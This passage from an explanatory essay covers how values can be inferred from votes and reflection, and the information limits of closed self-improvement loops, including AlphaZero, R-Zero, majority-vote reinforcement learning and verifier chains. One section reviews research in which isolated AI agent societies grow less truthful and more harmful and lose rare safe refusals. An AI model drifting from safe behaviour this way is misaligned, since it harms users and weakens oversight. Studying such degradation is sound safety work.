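The way people vote can also hide their values. Suppose people compare three merger plans, and after full consideration they would rank A first, B second and C third. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and also beats C in 60%. B beats C in 88%, because C's faults are obvious beside B. The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model, the usual method of giving each plan a single score, puts B first because B wins more of its comparisons overall. More votes at the same rates would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

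A different method might detect that A beats both of the others. But Xing proves that no method can generally separate value, attention and defaults using only such votes, because any set of values fits the votes if the defaults are chosen to match. An even split between two plans may mean that they are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that voters rarely notice. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, Xing found circular patterns too large to be sampling noise. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but real differences between voters could too.

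An even split is ambiguous in another way when the votes are anonymous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three groups of voters that would each split evenly between two options.

| Voters | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Choose "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean one way or the other at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
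| Half firmly prefer each option | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Have no preference and are forced to pick | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A million more anonymous votes couldn't distinguish these groups. Asking some people twice picks out the second group, and allowing "neither" picks out the third. A company could average out the first group's noise, but the second group's voters want different products. As with the founder's answers, it helps to know which answers came from the same person. Here, though, Saravanan and colleagues have to assume that people answer afresh the second time.

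### What a person would want on reflection

Value judgements also require a lot of computation. The founder might accept an offer because he hasn't noticed that a clause on page 212 lets the buyer close the factory. A model that had read the clause and learned that he cares about the factory could forecast that he would reject the offer once he understood it. That forecast would be a better guide to what he wants than his own first answer.

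The target in this reply is his reflective judgement, the verdict he would reach after tracing the consequences and thinking them through. Xing's model has the same target, and so does Irving and Askell's definition of alignment. Let θ be what the founder cares about, and let his reflective verdict on an offer X be

V = g(X, θ),

where g stands for all the work of tracing and weighing consequences. Anyone who has θ needs only computation for the rest, and the data processing inequality sets no limit on that.

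This changes how much the limit matters. If θ is one of 1,024 profiles, his verdicts on any number of offers satisfy

H(V₁,…,Vₙ | X₁,…,Xₙ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ 10 bits.

A chain that learned those 10 bits could judge a million offers as he would after long reflection, though he couldn't read that many in a lifetime. Real values surely take more than 10 bits to describe, but the same argument holds for any fixed number. The person has to supply the values only once, and computation can then apply them repeatedly. On this view, a chain of evaluators can greatly exceed the founder's own judgements about what he wants.

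The forecaster still has to learn θ from evidence about the founder. Two founders may have said and done all the same things so far, even though on reflection one would sell and the other would refuse. A forecaster with only their records and the offer has no basis for treating them differently. If 70% of founders with such a record would end up selling, no amount of computation can make the forecasts right more than 70% of the time. Founders may also differ in how they reflect. One might be moved by a visit to the factory and another by a spreadsheet, in which case g also depends on the person, and the forecaster has to learn more than a list of priorities.

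Reflection also may not always lead to one verdict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of survey questions changed people's reports of their own values, and in which some people reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. They consider reflective equilibrium underdefined, like other philosophical proposals for finding a person's true reward. Ten arguments can be heard in more than 3.6 million orders. If the founder's final verdict depends on the order, and he has no view about which order should count, his values don't determine the verdict and someone else has to choose the order. A forecast of his verdict can then be accurate for one way of reflecting and wrong for another that seems just as reasonable.

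A good record of predicting the founder's choices doesn't establish what he values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a hidden factor that predicts people's comparisons well need not be a stable value. It recommends testing such factors on new questions and checking their interpretation with the people concerned. For the founder, that could mean showing him the clause on page 212 and asking what he thinks now. He may not have considered the question before, and his reply is new evidence that raises the ceiling for every later evaluator.

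Such questions take up his time, so a system has to decide when to ask. Jeon and Van Roy show that two simple schedules do badly in their toy problem. An agent that asks all its questions at the start may settle permanently on the wrong option. One that asks at regular intervals for ever may keep asking after it no longer needs the answers. A method that weighs what each action would teach the agent against the loss it would cause does better, and its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

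## Training loops that feed on their own evaluations

Asking the founder takes up his time, and an accountant's ratings cost money, so developers would like evaluators that improve without human judgments. Board games provided an early success. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began with the rules of chess and random play. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that judged positions by features people had designed. Once fully trained, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

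AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search uses the network to explore many lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. It averages v over the positions it reaches. Suppose the network gives a 70% probability to capturing a knight, but a few moves later the search reaches positions where the opponent has trapped the queen and v is −0.8. The search then shifts most of its effort to other moves.

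After each game, training moves the network's estimate for every position towards the actual result z, and its move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π. It does so by reducing

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network now gives the capture a low probability before any search begins. The next search starts from better guesses, so it can look further ahead and find mistakes that the last one missed. DeepMind (2017) described the same loop in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program for Go. Iterated amplification has a similar structure, with a human and a team of agents in place of the search.

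The search alone can't improve the evaluator, because averaging random estimates gives another random estimate. But when checkmate is one move away, the search reaches the end of the game, where the rules give the true result. Once the network can recognise such positions, a search that starts a few moves earlier can rely on its estimates, so the network's judgement improves roughly from the end of the game backwards.

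### What the rules contribute

The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from any position. As with Cole's number, the conditional entropy of the result given the rules and the position is zero, so AlphaZero needed only computation to surpass human judgement. It also learned to use computation well, searching about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing games against itself and having the results scored. DeepMind's statement that it learned from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself" omits the scoring. Suppose a similar program learns chess, but a coin toss decides whether checkmate wins or loses the game, and only the code that scores finished games contains the outcome of the toss. The network's random starting weights have no information about that outcome. Without the scores, the program could never learn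 whether to pursue checkmate or avoid it, however many games it played against itself. After enough scored games, its weights would contain the full bit of information about the toss.

Silver and Sutton describe an "impenetrable ceiling" on the performance of systems whose reward is an expert's opinion. The rules of the game determined AlphaZero's reward, so an expert's misjudgements could not limit its performance.

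### A proof about closed loops

In a closed loop, the data and rewards all come from the model itself. Many systems that developers call self-improving are not closed. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require only that the process run without continuous human supervision, and they allow outside verifiers and teacher models.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the data processing inequality to loops that really are closed. They call the result *generative containment*. Let Wₜ be the model's weights in round t. The model generates data Dₜ, and training combines the weights and the data into new weights Wₜ₊₁. Assume that neither step uses any information about the target V beyond what Wₜ contains, and that any randomness is independent of V. Then

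V → Wₜ → (Wₜ, Dₜ) → Wₜ₊₁

is a Markov chain. The data come from the weights and independent randomness, so they add nothing about V to what the weights contain. Applying the inequality to the training step gives

I(V;Wₜ₊₁) ≤ I(V;Wₜ,Dₜ) = I(V;Wₜ).

This holds for every training method that meets the assumption. A model that starts with 3 bits of information about the founder's ten priorities will still have at most 3 bits after it invents a million merger offers, judges them all and trains on its own verdicts, though one new answer from the founder could add more.

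The proof limits very little in mathematics. The questions determine the answers, so a model can answer many more questions correctly without gaining any information about V.

### Fifteen rounds of training

Wang and colleagues also report experiments with R-Zero, a method that trains one model to generate questions and another to answer them. The questioner's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree, which favours questions of medium difficulty. The solver is rewarded for giving its own most common answer.

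In their main example, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, for 15 rounds. They tested it on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Accuracy per attempt | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
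| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4 and then fell well below its round 2 level. Containment doesn't explain this drop, because the run doesn't meet the theorem's assumption. The main text calls the run R-Zero, but the appendices describe it as a "vanilla" loop that marked answers against the correct ones. Wang and colleagues count such marking as outside information, so the bound allowed the model to gain information.

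A separate R-Zero run, which apparently used only the model's own majority answers, is a better test. Its accuracy peaked at 48.7% in round 9 and fell to 44.3% by round 15. In a comparison that used different test settings, R-Zero raised the same base model's MATH score from 68.0% to 79.4%. If the rewards did come only from the model's own answers, accuracy rose by about 11 points even though the bound ruled out any gain in information. The bound doesn't explain the decline after round 9 either, because a loop that never lost information would also satisfy it.

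Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition. Once a round's data contain little that is new, further training makes the model's usual solutions more likely and its rarer correct ones less likely. To detect this, they train a small language model on one round's text and measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. In the main example, this figure reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six methods, stopping based on this measure gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Stopping each method at its best round would have raised the average by at most a point.

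This makes it a useful warning sign, but it measures whether the text is new, not whether it is correct. A loop that made a new kind of mistake every round would never trigger it.

### Whether isolated agents must become unsafe

Earlier in the year, several of the same researchers made a bolder claim in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), arguing that a society of AI agents can't keep improving itself while staying completely isolated and safe. They represent safety as an ideal probability distribution over texts, one that strongly favours what people would consider safe, and measure how far the agents' outputs are from it. Isolated agents get no new evidence about this ideal, so the same Markov chain applies. The limit is more serious here than it was for mathematics because the target is human values.

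The inequality shows only that information about safety cannot increase, not that it "inevitably decays", as the paper's conclusion says. If a society keeps an archived copy of its original weights, and the archive counts as part of the system, it retains all the information it started with, however much the working agents change. One of the paper's remedies, rolling the system back to an earlier safe version, relies on such a copy. Keeping the information doesn't guarantee safety either, because agents could know exactly what people consider dangerous and still do it.

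The predicted decay comes from a separate argument about finite samples. If a behaviour makes up a fraction p of the agents' outputs and each round trains on N of them, the chance that none of the N shows the behaviour is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose one output in 10,000 is a refusal of a rare kind of dangerous request. A round with 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no such refusal. With 100,000 examples, the chance is less than 0.01%. Data from a round with no examples of a behaviour do nothing directly to maintain that behaviour.

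Wang and colleagues assume that a behaviour fades, by a roughly constant fraction on average, whenever the training data contain neither that behaviour nor anything similar. This is plausible, but a network might go on refusing rare requests because training on other tasks happens to preserve that behaviour. Their formal result also applies only once parts of the safe behaviour have become rare, and they conclude that isolated systems "typically" degrade, not that degradation is unavoidable.

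Random sampling also does not favour unsafe behaviour. In the simplest model, the frequencies in one round's sample become the next round's probabilities. If 90% of outputs are safe at the start, the expected share stays at 90% in every later round. With a fixed sample size, one kind of output eventually replaces all the others by chance, and there is a 90% chance that it is a safe kind. Rare behaviours, including safe ones, are the most likely to disappear. A steady drift towards harm needs another cause, such as rewards for agreeing with other agents.

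Wang and colleagues ran two isolated systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds, and both became less truthful. In the one that used reinforcement learning, the harmfulness of responses to attacks also rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Because both systems were isolated, the comparison can't separate the effects of isolation from those of further training. The paper also quotes threads from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents joined a made-up religion called Crustafarianism. Those threads show agents influencing one another in conversation, which is different from retraining on their own outputs.

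### Sharpening

A closed loop can make a model better at using information it already contains. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model towards responses with higher certainty, as measured by the model's own scores. This helps if higher-scoring responses are also better. The paper takes earlier successes as strong evidence that models often have "hidden knowledge", meaning that they give good responses high scores but have trouble generating them.

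Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Method A leads to three different answers equally often, so each of those complete solutions has a probability of 20%. Method B leads to one answer 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. If the model takes the most likely step each time, it starts with A and misses the most likely solution. A program can compare every complete solution when there are only two steps, but hundreds of steps produce far too many solutions to compare.

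Training can do some of this work in advance. The model makes many attempts, training rewards the highest-scoring ones, and the model later produces such solutions on the first try. AlphaZero's network similarly learned to avoid the bad capture without searching. In Xu and colleagues' terms, sharpening increases usable information while Shannon information stays the same or falls.

### A model that filters its own answers

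A closed loop can also improve a model that is better at checking answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much a model's answers improve when it filters them with its own verdicts.

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time and, when it checks its answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. For every 100 answers, it accepts 45 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 19 points over the original 50%. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, filtering would leave accuracy at 50%.

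Suppose that training on the accepted answers raises the model's accuracy to 69%, and the loop repeats. If the checker's mistakes are random and independent from round to round, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 90/40, or 2.25. Accuracy rises to 84% after the second round and 92% after the third. But if the checker always accepts the same wrong answers, the first round removes every mistake it can detect, and accuracy stays at 69% in every later round.

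Larger models didn't always gain more from checking their own work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Mind the Gap* tested seven sizes of the Qwen-1.5 model with three ways of checking combined. The relative gap, which is negative when a model's filtering makes its answers worse, was −1.4% for the smallest model, 9.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and −5.6% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

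### Rewarding the most popular answer

Some methods replace the checker with a vote. In *TTRL* (2025), a model answers the same question many times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards each attempt that matches it. This is a form of sharpening and needs no outside answer key.

Taking a majority vote over more attempts helps only if the right answer is already the most common one. Otherwise a wrong answer usually wins. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then rewards that wrong answer, so its share of the votes grows from round to round. Checking answers with tools can reverse this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of unreliability in such votes and concludes that one of them generally can't be found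 or corrected without outside supervision.

The data processing inequality applies to these rewards too. Let Y be one of the model's attempts at a question, R its true mark and R̂ the mark that the vote gives it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that

I(R;R̂) ≤ I(R;Y),

and calls this an "information collapse". Once again, the inequality also allows for no loss at all. If the most popular answer is right, every mark is correct and the two sides are equal.

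The two sides can be equal even when the vote is wrong. On a yes-or-no question where the wrong answer reliably wins the vote, every wrong attempt is rewarded and no right one is. These rewards are the exact reverse of the correct ones, so they contain just as much information. Mutual information doesn't measure whether a reward favors right or wrong answers, and training on these rewards still makes the model worse.

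### New abilities or old ones

If these loops mostly sharpen, they may only bring out abilities that a model already had. Yue and colleagues made the same argument in 2025 about reinforcement learning with reliable marking. In Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, such training mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Other work found that a model's first answers can improve while its solutions become less varied and it handles unfamiliar problems less well.

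Whether an ability is "already there" depends on how many attempts one allows. AlphaZero seems to be a clear counterexample, because it started from random play and became superhuman, but given enough attempts, a random player can in principle make any legal sequence of moves, including a brilliant one.

Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will find the whole proof on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice never. If training raises the chance to 90% per step, the model succeeds 12% of the time. This could be described as making an existing ability more reliable, or as giving the model the ability to prove the theorem. At 10% per step, the model would almost never earn a reward given only for the complete proof, but it could learn the steps from shorter proofs first.

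The 2026 results from the 15-round run don't show whether training did more than make familiar solutions more likely. If that were its only effect, one might expect accuracy per attempt to rise without any increase in the number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. Both rose between rounds 2 and 4, but the number of problems solved went only from 369 to 377, which could easily be chance, and both then fell. Eight attempts are also too few to show that the earlier model couldn't solve a problem.

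Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most self-improvement loops soon level off, and that even the most sophisticated ones depend on outside benchmarks. They also say it is still contested whether the gains models make while answering reflect real strategy or only existing abilities. For questions that determine their own answers, the information limit allows either view, because a model could acquire a new method of proof by computation alone.

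### A verifier with its own verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a working case of recursive evaluation, in which one model checks another's checks. A generator writes mathematical proofs, and a verifier looks for flaws in them. Training rewards the generator for good proofs and encourages it to find and fix flaws in its own work before submitting it. Because the verifier can report flaws that aren't there, a further check, called *meta-verification*, tests whether the reported flaws are real.

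As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to judge. The developers then use more computation for verification, use the results to label the hard proofs without human marking, and train the verifier on those labels. They use the improved verifier to train a better generator, and the cycle repeats.

An example shows why the second layer of checking matters. Suppose one check has a 20% chance of catching a subtle flaw. Sixteen independent checks then have a 97% chance of catching it. But if each check also has a 10% chance of reporting a false flaw in a sound proof, the 16 checks will wrongly flag 81% of sound proofs. Now suppose meta-verification rejects 95% of the false reports and keeps all the real ones. Only 8% of sound proofs are then left with a false report, and the chance of catching the real flaw is still 97%.

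Copies of the same verifier may all miss the same flaw, in which case adding more copies doesn't help. The finished model's strong performance on competition mathematics is better evidence of its ability than agreement between its own parts.

### A criterion beyond imitation

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim make a narrower case against closed loops in the revised 2026 version of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. The inequality sets an upper bound but gives no basis for choosing between methods that stay within it, so their main objection is instead that imitation has no direction.

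Let Q be a model's distribution over outputs, and train a successor R to predict those outputs. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If the original answers 60% of questions correctly, so does the copy. Sampling errors will make a real successor differ from the original, but nothing in the loss makes those differences improvements.

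Zenil and colleagues conclude that improvement needs a criterion beyond matching the model's current output. That criterion can be a proof checker, a measurement or the rules of a game, so a loop can run without people and still be open to correction. On this view, AlphaZero was not a closed loop even though it generated all its own games, because the rules determined who won.

This argument doesn't rule out sharpening. A majority vote uses only the model's own answers, but rewarding the winner makes the model give that answer more often, rather than reproducing the original proportions. This helps when the most common answers tend to be right. Zenil and colleagues' stronger worry is that a model and an evaluator trained on its outputs may increasingly agree without becoming more accurate.

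In one experiment, systems had to infer the hidden program behind a sequence. A closed loop trained on its own predictions ended with 53.8% accuracy. A loop that received independently verified observations reached 99.0%, and one that also chose which observations to request reached 100% in fewer rounds. All three were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so checking consistency could not identify the failing loop. The verified observations gave the successful loops new information about the hidden program. The result supports a limit on closed loops when information is missing, but it doesn't show that they must fail at problems that need only computation.

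The revised paper also drops the idea that outside data must always make up some minimum share of training. Suppose each round's model exactly learns a mixture of outside data and its predecessor's outputs. If the outside share is α, a fraction 1 − α of the previous error remains after the round. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a hundredth of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error continues to approach zero even as the outside share does. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the outside share shrinks too quickly, and at least half of the original error remains however long the loop runs.
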